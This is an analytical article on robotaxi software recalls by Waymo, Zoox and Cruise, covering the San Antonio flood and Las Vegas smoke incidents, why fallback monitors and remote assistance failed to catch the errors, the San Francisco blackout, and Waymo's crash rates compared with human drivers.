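*Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026), by the Texas radio station KEDT, reports that another empty Waymo car had become stranded in flood water in San Antonio earlier in April. Waymo's chronology begins on 20 April and omits that event. The car may have been on a slower road, which would put the event outside the defect as Waymo defines it. Even so, Waymo already had some warning that its cars could get stranded in the city's floods.

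### New weather rules, same software

Waymo applied its interim remedy to every car on the day of the event, four days before its Safety Board decided on a recall. The remedy excluded more of the conditions in which a car was likely to encounter a flooded, higher-speed road, using weather controls to restrict driving at risky times and map changes to restrict it in risky places.

In the filing, Waymo defines the recalled product as the driving system "prior to operational changes made on April 20, 2026". A car could therefore receive the interim remedy without a change to how it responded to water. The Los Angeles Times article *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* calls the remedy an interim software update, but Waymo lists only the weather controls and maps as the remedy.

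Waymo kept at least part of its fleet on the road during the recall. A company spokesperson told Local News Matters (2026) that Bay Area service continued without disruption, although CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) gives the impression that Waymo withdrew all 3,791 vehicles. In San Antonio, Waymo stopped carrying passengers, but its cars kept driving empty.

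Waymo had used weather limits before, pausing San Francisco service at Christmas 2025 because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars* reports that two such warnings were in effect in the San Antonio area on 20 April, both marked as a "considerable" threat. If either came before the car reached the water, under the old rules it was not enough to keep cars off that road, a kind of mistake that a company can correct in a day.

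### Atlanta flooded before the alert

A month later, on 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour. An empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo said this was the only car that needed recovery and that "a handful" of others were "temporarily waylaid", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026).

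Passengers were also caught in the storm. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, was commuting in a Waymo that got stuck three times. The trip took two and a half hours instead of the usual 20 minutes.

Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that the flood measures from the recall were in place, but that the streets had flooded before a flash flood advisory. Waymo also uses forecasts and live weather, so it should have had some information even without an advisory. Still, the explanation is plausible, and it points to a basic weakness of the interim remedy. A weather rule can only react to weather that somebody has forecast or measured, and a few low-lying streets can flood while most of a city remains passable. If the rule did not keep a car away from a flooded street, the car depended on the software that had driven into the water in San Antonio.

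A video in AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) shows a Waymo stalled on North Avenue in Atlanta with water almost up to its headlights, so the restrictions had not kept every car out of deep water. The event does not prove that the same defect was responsible, because Waymo has not said whether the car detected the water or whether the road counted as higher-speed.

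Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, Austin, Dallas and Houston, while San Antonio remained closed to passengers. Atlanta reopened after a week.

### A final remedy that Waymo has not described

On 11 May, NHTSA's recall division told Waymo that its report did not describe the remedy. The letter, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), includes the line "AMENDED 573 REQUIRED". No amended report appears to be public as of late November 2026. For the June freeway recall, Waymo sent NHTSA a revised report with a software remedy within three weeks. Neither of the recalls Waymo filed in November covers flooding.

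Waymo has nevertheless been changing its software. *Waymo is halting all U.S. freeway rides and pausing Atlanta service* (Tolomia, 2026) reported in May that the company was working on detecting flooded roads. Waymo told AccuWeather that month that its "additional software safeguards" included limiting access to areas where flash floods could occur, another restriction on where the cars drive.

Karlis (2026) reports in *Waymo resumes picking up San Antonio customers* that passengers in the city could ride again by 17 September, almost five months after the car was lost. Waymo had by then adjusted its alerts to react faster to heavy rain, according to CultureMap San Antonio, and updated the software to detect flood water better and change the car's navigation. In October, Waymo opened the service to everyone in the city. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio*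 (2026) also links the pause to software work on flood detection.

This update may be the final remedy, but Waymo has not said so publicly. The emphasis on detection is a little odd, since the car on 20 April had detected the water. Better detection could help if it lets the software estimate the water's depth or find the water sooner. The change to navigation seems to address the defect more directly, if cars now turn away from roads they would previously have entered slowly.

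### Cars that stopped at the water

On 18 November, a storm dropped 2.31 inches of rain on central San Francisco. Waymo had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026), but did not suspend service until after 11 am. Mayor Daniel Lurie counted at least five Waymo cars stuck on flooded streets.

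At least one of the cars did not enter the water. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes water spouting from manholes and flooding two lanes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few lanes that other drivers could still use. The car in San Antonio should have stopped too, but after stopping, the car on Oak Street also needed to back up, turn round or find the passable part of the road.

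Remote help did not always solve this quickly. One passenger, Amy Gutiérrez, said her car stopped at a flooded junction and staff took half an hour to get it into the right lane. During a storm, many cars may need such help at once.

These cars probably had the September software, although no public account confirms it. They may have stopped because the software had become more cautious around water. Their behaviour could equally reflect the original design, because the recall concerns only higher-speed roads and the cars may always have stopped for floods on city streets. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) describes the cars as "seemingly unable (or unwilling)" to drive through water, and viewers often can't tell which from a video of a stationary car.

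Service resumed the next day. Waymo suspended it before the next storm, at 4 am on 23 November, and did not announce when it would return. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

### A fire scene behind smoke

A Zoox robotaxi drove into heavy smoke in Las Vegas on 20 June, according to The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. The smoke hid an active fire scene that nobody had yet marked with cones. In its report to NHTSA, Zoox says the empty robotaxi entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it as it reversed, and first responders then placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries.

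The defect is that the software "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". That wording could also describe software that detects smoke but responds poorly, as happened with the flood water, but NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) summarises the problem as a failure to detect. Zoox describes its update as improving an "existing capability", so the software already had some ability to handle smoke.

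The braking kept the robotaxi from going further into the scene. Zoox does not disclose whether the main software or the separate Collision Avoidance System triggered the braking. The remote operator then helped clear the way, which mattered because a robotaxi that stops safely at a fire can still obstruct the crews. Zoox reports no remote involvement before the car entered the scene, as would be expected if the software had not recognised the smoke as a reason to request remote help.

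A collision-avoidance system also has trouble in smoke because it may detect an obstacle too late. Suppose a robotaxi enters smoke at 35 mph and its sensors can detect a fire hose or a firefighter only 10 metres ahead. If it brakes at 6 metres per second squared as soon as it detects one, it still hits it at about 25 mph. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at 24 mph or less. The car therefore has to slow down because of the smoke itself, before it detects an obstacle.

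As an interim remedy, Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping robotaxis away from active fires, but it does not explain how these work. According to its revised report to NHTSA, it made this change after deciding on a recall on 7 July, which was at least 17 days after the event. It released new software to all affected robotaxis on 15 July. In the revised report, Zoox confirms that the remedy is a software update for detecting and responding to heavy smoke, but does not say whether a robotaxi now slows, stops or takes another route.

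Zoox found no other event of this kind, but this is only weak evidence that such events are rare, because the recalled software had been on public roads for less than three months in a fleet of 105 vehicles. In July, the head of NHTSA warned of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026).

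### Restricting the cars or repairing the software

Speed is the best argument for restricting the operating scope first. Waymo could restrict it within hours because it did not need to find out which part of the software had failed. A car that stays out of a flood-prone area avoids the water there whether the error is in perception or the planner. Zoox needed 25 days to get new software onto its robotaxis, and Waymo apparently took much longer to improve how its cars handle floods.

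A restriction relies on advance information, though, and much less of it is available for some hazards than for others. Meteorologists can often forecast heavy rain hours ahead, but nobody forecasts a building fire, so Zoox can steer its robotaxis away only after a report of the fire reaches the company. If a robotaxi gets there before then, only software that recognises the smoke can stop it from driving in.

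Restrictions also disrupt more people's travel as a service grows. Waymo told the Los Angeles Times in the spring that it provided over half a million trips a week, and the newspaper counted 10 major cities with service, which averages about 7,000 trips per city per day. Closing San Antonio to passengers for months caused relatively little disruption because Waymo had only a few dozen cars there. Waymo runs hundreds in San Francisco, so even a single day without service there affects far more people. Some of them will travel in other cars, whose drivers can also misjudge a flooded road.

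Waymo faces a similar trade-off in deciding when to pause service. On 18 November, it kept some cars running until streets were under water, and several got stuck. On 23 November, it stopped before the storm and gave up trips that its cars might have completed safely. Waymo could wait longer if its software could reliably stop short of deep water and find a route around it, but the cars on Oak Street and at Gutiérrez's junction had not found one.

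## Why the fallback layers did not act

Cruise, Waymo and Zoox have filed at least 17 recalls for errors in driving software since 2022: four by Cruise, eight by Waymo and five by Zoox. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the June 2026 freeway recall as Waymo's sixth, and two more followed in November. The table's last column lists what companies and investigators have disclosed about any fallback layer.

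| Recall | Error | Age of the flaw | Hazard detected? | Known fallback response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise 22E-072, oncoming Prius | Prediction | Unclear | Yes | None reported |
| Cruise 23E-029, jointed bus | Prediction | New in January 2023 | Yes | None reported; car braked late |
| Cruise 23E-086, pedestrian | Wrong location of impact | Two years of software | Partly | Collision response pulled over; wheel diagnostic stopped the car |
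| Waymo 24E-013, towed pickup | Prediction | At least 21 months | Yes | None reported |
| Waymo 24E-049, pole | Low damage score, no map edge | Software from March 2022 | Yes | None reported |
| Cruise 24E-067, unneeded braking | Prediction, close-range sensing or planning | Software from June 2021 | False alarm | None reported |
| Zoox 25E019, unneeded braking | Excess caution, prediction | Unclear | False alarm | Safety drivers took over after the braking |
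| Zoox 25E029, car edging out | Overconfident prediction | Software from August 2024 | Yes | Car braked hard; responsible layer not disclosed |
| Waymo 25E034, gates and chains | Detection or response | Collisions from December 2022 | Varied | None reported |
| Zoox 25E037, fallen rider | Lost track of a person | Software from August 2024 | Lost | Impact detector's response not disclosed |
| Waymo 25E084, school buses | Prediction plus courtesy rule | New in August 2025 | Yes | None reported |
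| Zoox 25E090, lane lines | Wrong labels, late route changes, poor manoeuvres | Software from March 2025 | Varied | None reported |
| Waymo 26E026, flood water | Slowed instead of stopping | Software from March 2022 | Yes | None reported |
| Waymo 26E035, freeway roadworks | Recognition or ranking | Software from March 2022 | Missed or ranked too low | None reported |
| Zoox 26E044, smoke | Detection | Under three months of software | No | Car braked after entry; remote operator guided it out |
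| Waymo 26E086, closed freeway lanes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | None reported |
| Waymo 26E087, police officer | Let a stop order lapse | Unclear | Yes, then hidden | None reported |

Cruise traced the bus error to a particular release, and Waymo did the same for the school-bus error. The other start dates are weaker evidence of when the errors began, since March 2022 may only mark the first driverless software of its generation. For gates and chains, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers software versions earlier than the 7 November 2024 release, so the table gives the date of the first known collision instead of a start date.

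Seven rows have a plain "yes" for detection, so better sensors alone would probably not have prevented those errors. Only three rows contain a confirmed response by a fallback layer.

### What makes a fallback start

An automatic fallback relies on a monitor that runs while the car drives and returns either "healthy" or "unhealthy". The fallback acts only on "unhealthy". How well it protects against the software's misjudgments therefore depends on P(alarm | error), the probability that the monitor raises an alarm when the software has misjudged the scene.

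Many monitors check diagnostics for faults such as missing messages, computer failures or a steering motor that does not respond. When software that is running normally makes a wrong prediction, none of these readings change. The alarm is then statistically independent of the error, so the fallback is no more likely to act during the error than at any other time. If diagnostics raise an alarm in one driving minute out of 100,000, they will also raise one in only one out of 100,000 minutes in which the software is dangerously wrong.

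A monitor can also raise an alarm when the software's confidence in its own output falls below a threshold, but it then misses errors made with higher confidence. Raising the threshold catches more errors but also interrupts more driving that would have gone well. If the software assigns 99% confidence to a path that the other car does not take, the monitor raises an alarm only if its threshold is above 99%, and a monitor that strict would probably interrupt a great deal of ordinary driving.

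To catch a confident error, the monitor needs evidence independent of that error. A second system with different sensors or algorithms can supply it. The car can also compare its prediction for half a second ahead with what it observes half a second later.

In the earlier invented example of a stopped obstacle, such a comparison could catch the error quickly. The car is travelling at 20 mph, 10 metres from the obstacle, and the software expects the obstacle to move off at the same speed. The gap between the predicted and real positions grows by 8.9 metres a second, so it reaches one metre after about 0.11 seconds. The car has room to stop after a delay of up to 0.37 seconds, so it could still stop if the monitor made the software drop the prediction when the gap reached one metre.

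Ordinary driving would also set off this monitor. If the software expects a vehicle to hold its speed but the vehicle brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it will be about a metre behind its predicted position after 0.8 seconds. This false alarm does almost no harm if the software only switches to the observed motion, but it does much more if every alarm triggers an emergency stop.

### Two copies of the same mistake

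Backup computers are useful because two separate machines rarely break at the same time. If each of two computers fails on one trip in 10,000, for unrelated reasons, both will fail on the same trip only once in 100 million trips.

If both computers are sound but run the same flawed model on the same sensor data, they make the same wrong predictions. A model that errs on one trip in 10,000 would make both computers fail on the same trips, so the second adds no protection against this error. Waymo's newest hardware has two computers that can each run the full workload. If they run the same software, comparing their outputs could reveal a damaged chip but not a prediction error they share.

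A second system of a different design falls somewhere between these extremes. In the table below, it is assumed to fail in 10% of the cases where the first system fails. The failure rates are invented, but 500,000 trips a week is roughly the volume Waymo reported in spring 2026.

| Second system | Both fail on | At 500,000 trips a week |
|---|---|---|
| Independent computer | 1 trip in 100 million | Once in almost four years |
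| Different design, 10% overlap | 1 trip in 100,000 | 5 times a week |
| Copy of the same model | 1 trip in 10,000 | 50 times a week |

An overlap of 10% makes joint failures 1,000 times as common as they would be if the failures were fully independent. Some overlap is hard to avoid because certain scenes are difficult for any design. Thick smoke degrades both cameras and lidar, and a passing bus can hide a police officer from every sensor on the car.

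Robotaxis running identical software also cannot be relied on to avoid each other's mistakes, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup. A human driver may well avoid a mistake that the driver ahead has made.

### When nothing set the fallback off

Most of the recalls show no sign that any fallback started. The companies reported no broken parts, so the diagnostics had nothing to detect. The wider triggers, such as requesting remote help or stopping because of bad conditions, depend on the software recognising a problem, which it often failed to do.

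The error in the officer recall looked like normal driving from inside the car. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, an article about the filing in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong, reports Waymo's finding that the system did not sufficiently retain an officer's order while its view of the officer was blocked. Waymo linked one collision to this error. A crash report on Platform Aeronaut describes what is probably the same collision, in Austin in May 2026. The car stopped where police were directing traffic, waited for cross traffic to clear and entered the junction. The report gives a speed of 8 mph. Once the system had lost the order, it treated this as an ordinary departure from a junction, which gave it no reason to make a safe stop or call remote staff.

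The flood case is stranger because the software had detected that the water might be impassable, according to the report NHTSA published. A monitor for uncertain hazards could have used that output to stop the car. Either no such monitor existed, or it let the car continue as long as it slowed.

Restrictions that staff impose from outside the car do not depend on the software recognising a hazard, but staff still have to know where the hazard is. According to Tiền Phong, Waymo narrowed its operating scope on 6 November 2026 to keep its cars away from closed freeway lanes. Three more cars drove into coned-off roadworks on 9 November, and Waymo added more restrictions over the next two days. The newspaper also reports that the eight earlier cars had not correctly recognised lanes closed with cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles. Other press accounts do not give this explanation, and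 it is unclear whether it comes from the filing or is the newspaper's own interpretation. If it is right, those cars could not have asked for help with the closures, because they had not recognised them.

### A fallback misled by the same error

Cruise's collision response started after the October 2023 pedestrian crash, but it selected the wrong manoeuvre. This layer had a separate task from the main driving software but relied on the same kind of evidence, so when the software tracked the pedestrian incorrectly, the layer was bound to get the impact wrong too.

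The car stopped because of different evidence, the rotation of one wheel. The diagnosis was false, but something was in fact holding the wheel back. That is a good argument for including physical signals, such as unexpected resistance, in the decision to move after a collision.

Zoox's separate impact detector comes closest to such a check in these filings. It would not detect someone who trips and falls next to a stationary robotaxi without touching it, a situation also covered by the defect report that NHTSA published. An interlock that stops the car from setting off would need to detect the person rather than the impact.

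### A human who approved the error

In the Austin school-bus event of 12 January 2026, the car's monitor worked, since the car stopped and requested remote assistance. The human fallback failed when the remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

A human fallback catches an error only if the car requests help and the person then answers correctly, so the two probabilities multiply. If a car requests help in 80% of the cases in which it would otherwise go wrong, and remote staff answer correctly 95% of the time, the layer catches 76% of the errors. In another 4%, staff approve the mistake, and in the remaining 20%, the car never requests help. Raising staff accuracy to 99% would increase the share caught only to about 79%, while getting the car to request help in 95% of the cases instead would increase it to about 90%.

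Help can also come too late, as it did when Cruise's remote staff connected after the car had begun to drag the pedestrian.

### Did a separate collision-avoidance system act?

The recall reports do not show whether a separate collision-avoidance system intervened in any of these events. Press accounts of Waymo's November 2026 filings do not mention such a system.

In 2020, Waymo described a system that would slow or stop the car if the main software failed to respond to a hazard just ahead. A wooden utility pole in front of a car moving at 8 mph would seem to be such a hazard, but Waymo has not said why the system did not prevent the crash. The system may have been absent or inactive, used the same low damage score as the main software, or braked too late. Each explanation would call for a different repair.

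The fallback layers' inaction is easier to explain for the towed pickup. All the vehicles were moving the same way at similar speeds, so the car closed the gap slowly, which might not have triggered a system tuned for violent collisions. In the cases involving school buses, flood water and closed lanes, there was usually no object about to hit the car, so a collision-avoidance system that did not act would have worked as designed.

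Zoox's robotaxis braked hard after the car in Las Vegas stopped at the road's edge, and again inside the fire scene. Either the main software or the separate system could have ordered the braking. If the separate system did, that is evidence that it reacts to the main software's errors, though it reacted too late in Las Vegas.

### What other checks might have caught

Engineers can add monitors that check the software's perception and predictions instead of the hardware. The recall reports give no detection or false-alarm rates for such monitors, so their likely effect in these cases can only be inferred from the errors the companies describe.

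Uncertainty estimates attach a probability to each judgment, and the car slows down or asks for help when the probability is too low. Developers can obtain these estimates by running several separately trained models and treating disagreement as doubt. Waymo's June 2026 freeway remedy includes a similar rule. According to the report published by NHTSA, the car reduces speed when it detects that it "may be in a construction zone". Such a rule might also have stopped the car at the flood. It would not have helped with Zoox's overconfident prediction, because the probability itself was wrong. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, in which case there is no disagreement to detect.

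A detector for unfamiliar inputs instead checks whether the scene resembles those that engineers used to build and test the software. It may well have flagged the pickup towed backwards at an angle, and the smoke. But San Francisco's jointed buses passed Cruise's cars every day, and utility poles and school buses are among the most familiar objects on American roads. In most of the 17 recalls, such a detector would probably not have raised an alarm. It would also react to unusual but harmless objects. Waymo's fleet was driving two million miles a week in late 2025, so one such object every 1,000 miles would produce 2,000 alarms a week.

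A second perception system with its own sensors and algorithms looks more promising for physical obstacles. It could measure how fast the car is approaching the nearest solid surface without identifying the object. If it acted early enough, it would avoid the errors caused by the pole's damage score, the bus's hidden front section and the pickup's misleading orientation. In the pedestrian crash, one of Cruise's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout, so a system that monitored the area right around the car might have detected her. The drawback is needless braking for steam or a drifting plastic bag, which a damage score is presumably meant to prevent.

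Fixed traffic-rule checks address a different group of errors. A small, separate program could veto any plan to pass a school bus with flashing lights, or to leave a junction before an officer withdraws an order to stop. The school-bus defect is the clearest case, because the cars had already stopped or were stopping when the courtesy rule made them proceed. A veto would have prevented this regardless of the new prediction method's output. Waymo's hotfix gave stopping for school buses much the same priority within its main software.

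A rule check still depends on perception to recognise the lights, the officer or the cones. It would not have helped in the smoke, and no traffic rule describes how a pickup with turned wheels moves. Overly strict rules also cause problems, because a robotaxi that may never cross a lane line will get stuck behind a double-parked van.

Judging by these descriptions, a distance check that ignores object type and a short list of traffic rules would together have covered more of the cases than either method of estimating the software's own uncertainty. This ranking is tentative. The two braking recalls are also a reason to be careful about adding monitors, because those cars braked for hazards that did not exist and motorcyclists behind them were hurt.

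### What caution cost in the San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first request confirmation from remote staff and wait for the answer. This is a runtime monitor in a large fleet, which keeps a car stopped when its software is uncertain. The blackout produced unusually detailed figures on what happens when thousands of these cases arise at once.

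The cars mostly handled the driving. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, later told city supervisors that the system's "cautious approach" to dark intersections had contributed to the trouble.

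In a timeline for California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that some signals were out by noon and that its cars had no notable difficulty with them for the first hours. At about 5 pm, requests to remote staff rose well above normal and the staff fell behind. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that count as needing outside help under the regulator's definition. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest.

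The cars averaged almost two long stops each, but that figure includes cars stuck in ordinary congestion or behind other vehicles, so it is not a count of false alarms. Waymo points out that only an expert review of each stop could establish whether the car had needed the assistance. Without that review, people outside the company cannot calculate how often the confirmation requests prevented a mistake and how often they only delayed a correct decision.

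Queues explain why the trouble came so suddenly. For example, a remote team that can answer 40 requests a minute can keep up with 800 cars if each car requests help once every 25 minutes of driving, which produces 32 requests a minute. If each car requests help once every 16 minutes instead, 800 moving cars would produce 50 requests a minute, more than the team can answer. Stopped cars then accumulate until only 640 are still driving, because 640 cars produce exactly 40 requests a minute. The other 160 are stopped, each for about four minutes at a time. A moderate increase in how often each car needs help therefore leaves a fifth of the fleet blocking the road.

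One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his flat and that his Uber driver had to swerve through them. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites 42 separate reports of incidents with autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stationary Waymo cars blocked public transport, in one case delaying a vehicle by 41 minutes. A disabled Waymo also stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. SFMTA does not report how the delay affected the patient. It cautions that its count is probably too low because staff had more urgent work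 than recording such events, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended service. Suspending service prevents new trips but does not move cars already waiting at junctions.

Waymo's hotline for first responders, the backup for clearing stuck cars, failed at the same time as its remote team. Emergency dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to the hotline, mostly on hold by the city's account. At a later hearing, summarised by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo attributed the slow answers to both its cars and the hotline to the surge in requests. The remote team and the hotline were supposed to be separate ways of clearing a car, but one event overwhelmed both. The surge may not be the whole explanation, because SFMTA describes an earlier emergency, in June 2025,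 when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without getting effective help.

Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A city cannot rely on a mayor's phone call as a fallback layer in an earthquake.

Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead traffic lights. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This is a sensible improvement because the context removes uncertainty instead of just making the cars ignore it. But fewer requests also give remote staff fewer chances to catch a real mistake.

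The San Francisco blackout and the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin occurred 23 days apart. During the blackout, cars waited too long for approval of something they could mostly do safely, while the car in Austin quickly received approval for something it should not have done. Hiring more staff would shorten such waits but would not by itself prevent wrong approvals.

### Were the failed parts machine-learned?

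Public evidence does not show that machine learning produced any of the 17 errors. The prediction errors are the most plausible candidates, since all three companies have said they use machine learning in their driving software. Exponent, the consultancy that investigated the Cruise pedestrian crash, identified Cruise's pedestrian prediction model as deep learning, but Cruise recalled a different part of its software.

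The wording of the filings leaves it mostly unclear whether the software involved was a trained model or hand-written code. Zoox's "inaccurately confident prediction" suggests software that outputs probabilities, which engineers can obtain from a trained model or from hand-written formulas. In the school-bus report published by NHTSA, Waymo writes that the system "determined" that it might be in the way and "reasoned" that it should proceed. Those verbs could describe a trained model or a few lines of ordinary code. The subject line of NHTSA's letter to Waymo, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), names only "software".

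Some contributing errors probably did not come from machine learning. Staff prepare the maps, so the missing road edge beside the pole and the mislabelled lane edge in the Cruise crash were most likely mistakes in map data or in the rules for preparing it. Waymo calls the courtesy towards buses a designed feature, which suggests that engineers wrote it as a rule, though they could also have trained the car to behave that way.

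Diagnostics miss a badly written rule just as they miss a badly trained model, and a second computer running a copy of the software repeats either error. The two differ mainly in how engineers fix them. Engineers can read a written rule and work out where else it applies, as Waymo could have done with a rule that ranked courtesy above obeying red lights. With a trained model, they have to estimate from tests how far the error extends, and a fix for one kind of bus may not work for another.

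## What recall filings can and cannot prove

Each of the 17 recalls is good evidence that a certain kind of error got past the fallback layers at least once, which is enough to refute any claim that the layers catch everything. The recalls don't show how often the layers fail, because when a layer corrects a misjudgement in time, there is usually no crash or citation, and the company has no reason to file a recall.

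### Ten recalls and two very different fallback layers

Suppose a company has filed ten recalls, each after one dangerous error that its fallback layer missed. The layer could be poor or excellent:

| Dangerous errors by the software | Share the fallback layer catches | Errors caught | Errors missed, each leading to a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 99.9% | 9,990 | 10 |

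The public would see the same ten recalls in both cases. The catch rate is 1 − 10/N, where N is the number of dangerous errors the software made, and companies do not disclose N in their filings. Companies also may not file for every missed error. If the company in the second row filed for only one in five, its ten recalls would represent 50 missed errors, and the catch rate would be 99.5%.

Engineers could directly estimate how often a fallback layer catches wrong predictions by inserting some into simulated drives and counting how many it catches. If it caught all of 3,000 inserted errors, they could be 95% confident that it catches at least 99.9% of errors like those. But engineers can only insert errors they have thought of, so they would not test a wrong prediction about a pickup with turned wheels unless they had thought of that case. A company could also have experts review every time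 a fallback layer acted on the road, and publish how many interventions prevented a collision.

### What the documents leave out

Companies write the recall reports, and Waymo left the cause field blank in at least four of its eight: those on the pole, the gates and chains, the flood and the freeway roadworks. A company can still explain an error elsewhere on the form, as Waymo did in the school-bus report published by NHTSA, where it described the courtesy rule in the defect section. It gave no comparable explanation in the report on gates and chains.

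Crash reports have similar gaps. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the IIHS study of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, examined reports on 977 incidents from several companies. Nearly all the written accounts had redactions, and some were redacted in full.

The unredacted text can also mislead. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, used a language model to classify crashes from the companies' written accounts and compared the results with other fields in the same reports. In at least 20 of the 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, the account omitted it. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car had struck the other party, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the account alone. Jang attributes this to the way companies frame their crashes. The model's mistakes may have contributed, but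 anyone who relies on these accounts alone is likely to underestimate how often the automated car hit something.

Companies also differ in how readily they file. Zoox filed a recall over 62 lane crossings that caused no collision, while Waymo filed one over gates and chains only after 16 collisions and a year of investigation. Cruise and Zoox each filed at least one recall mainly because NHTSA wanted them to. So Waymo's eight recalls and Zoox's five do not show which company has better software. Recall counts depend on how far each fleet drives, how hard each company searches its own data, and what it considers a defect. Treating every recall as a failure would give companies a reason to search less for defects.

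### How Waymo compares with human drivers

Crash rates avoid part of the selection problem because they include the miles on which nothing went wrong. They are available mainly for Waymo, the only one of the three companies to publish detailed driverless mileage.

On its safety data page, Waymo compares 271.3 million driverless miles, driven up to June 2026 in five metropolitan areas, with human driving on surface streets in the same areas. The approximate intervals below are based on the crash counts implied by Waymo's rates and ignore uncertainty about the human rate.

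| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The last interval is the widest because it rests on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

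Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into 11 types. According to Jang's summary, the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions.

The IIHS study is a preprint that relies on Waymo's mileage figures but is otherwise independent of the company. Teoh and colleagues read each crash account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test among driverless Waymo cars between 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% interval 60–75%). The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower (68–89%).

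Insurance claims support the same conclusion. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, they had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims.

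Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller in rear-end crashes. In its data, injuries in these crashes were 48% less frequent, compared with 96% for collisions between vehicles at junctions. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Waymo cars were also hit from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that figure includes no difference. These results are consistent with some unneeded braking but don't show that it happened.

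### Objections to the comparison

The human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider this a legitimate benchmark for how people actually drive, but warn that beating it does not make a robotaxi "safe". A sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat, and nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.

Robotaxis also often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car. Jang studied driverless crashes from several companies and found that 28% of the more serious ones injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The share was 44% when the robotaxi was occupied, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash causes injury. Empty cars cannot explain why Waymo crashes less often, and the IIHS study also found a large reduction in crashes.

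Waymo's figures also exclude some of the driving discussed in the recalls. They cover only surface streets, and they count only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car, as police data do for human drivers. If a robotaxi stopped across a lane and two other cars collided while avoiding it, the crash would not count. According to Quartz (2026), analysts also object that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

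The totals also combine miles driven on different software versions over several years. A flaw introduced in one release that lasted three months would barely affect a rate calculated over 271 million miles, so a good average is weak evidence about the newest version.

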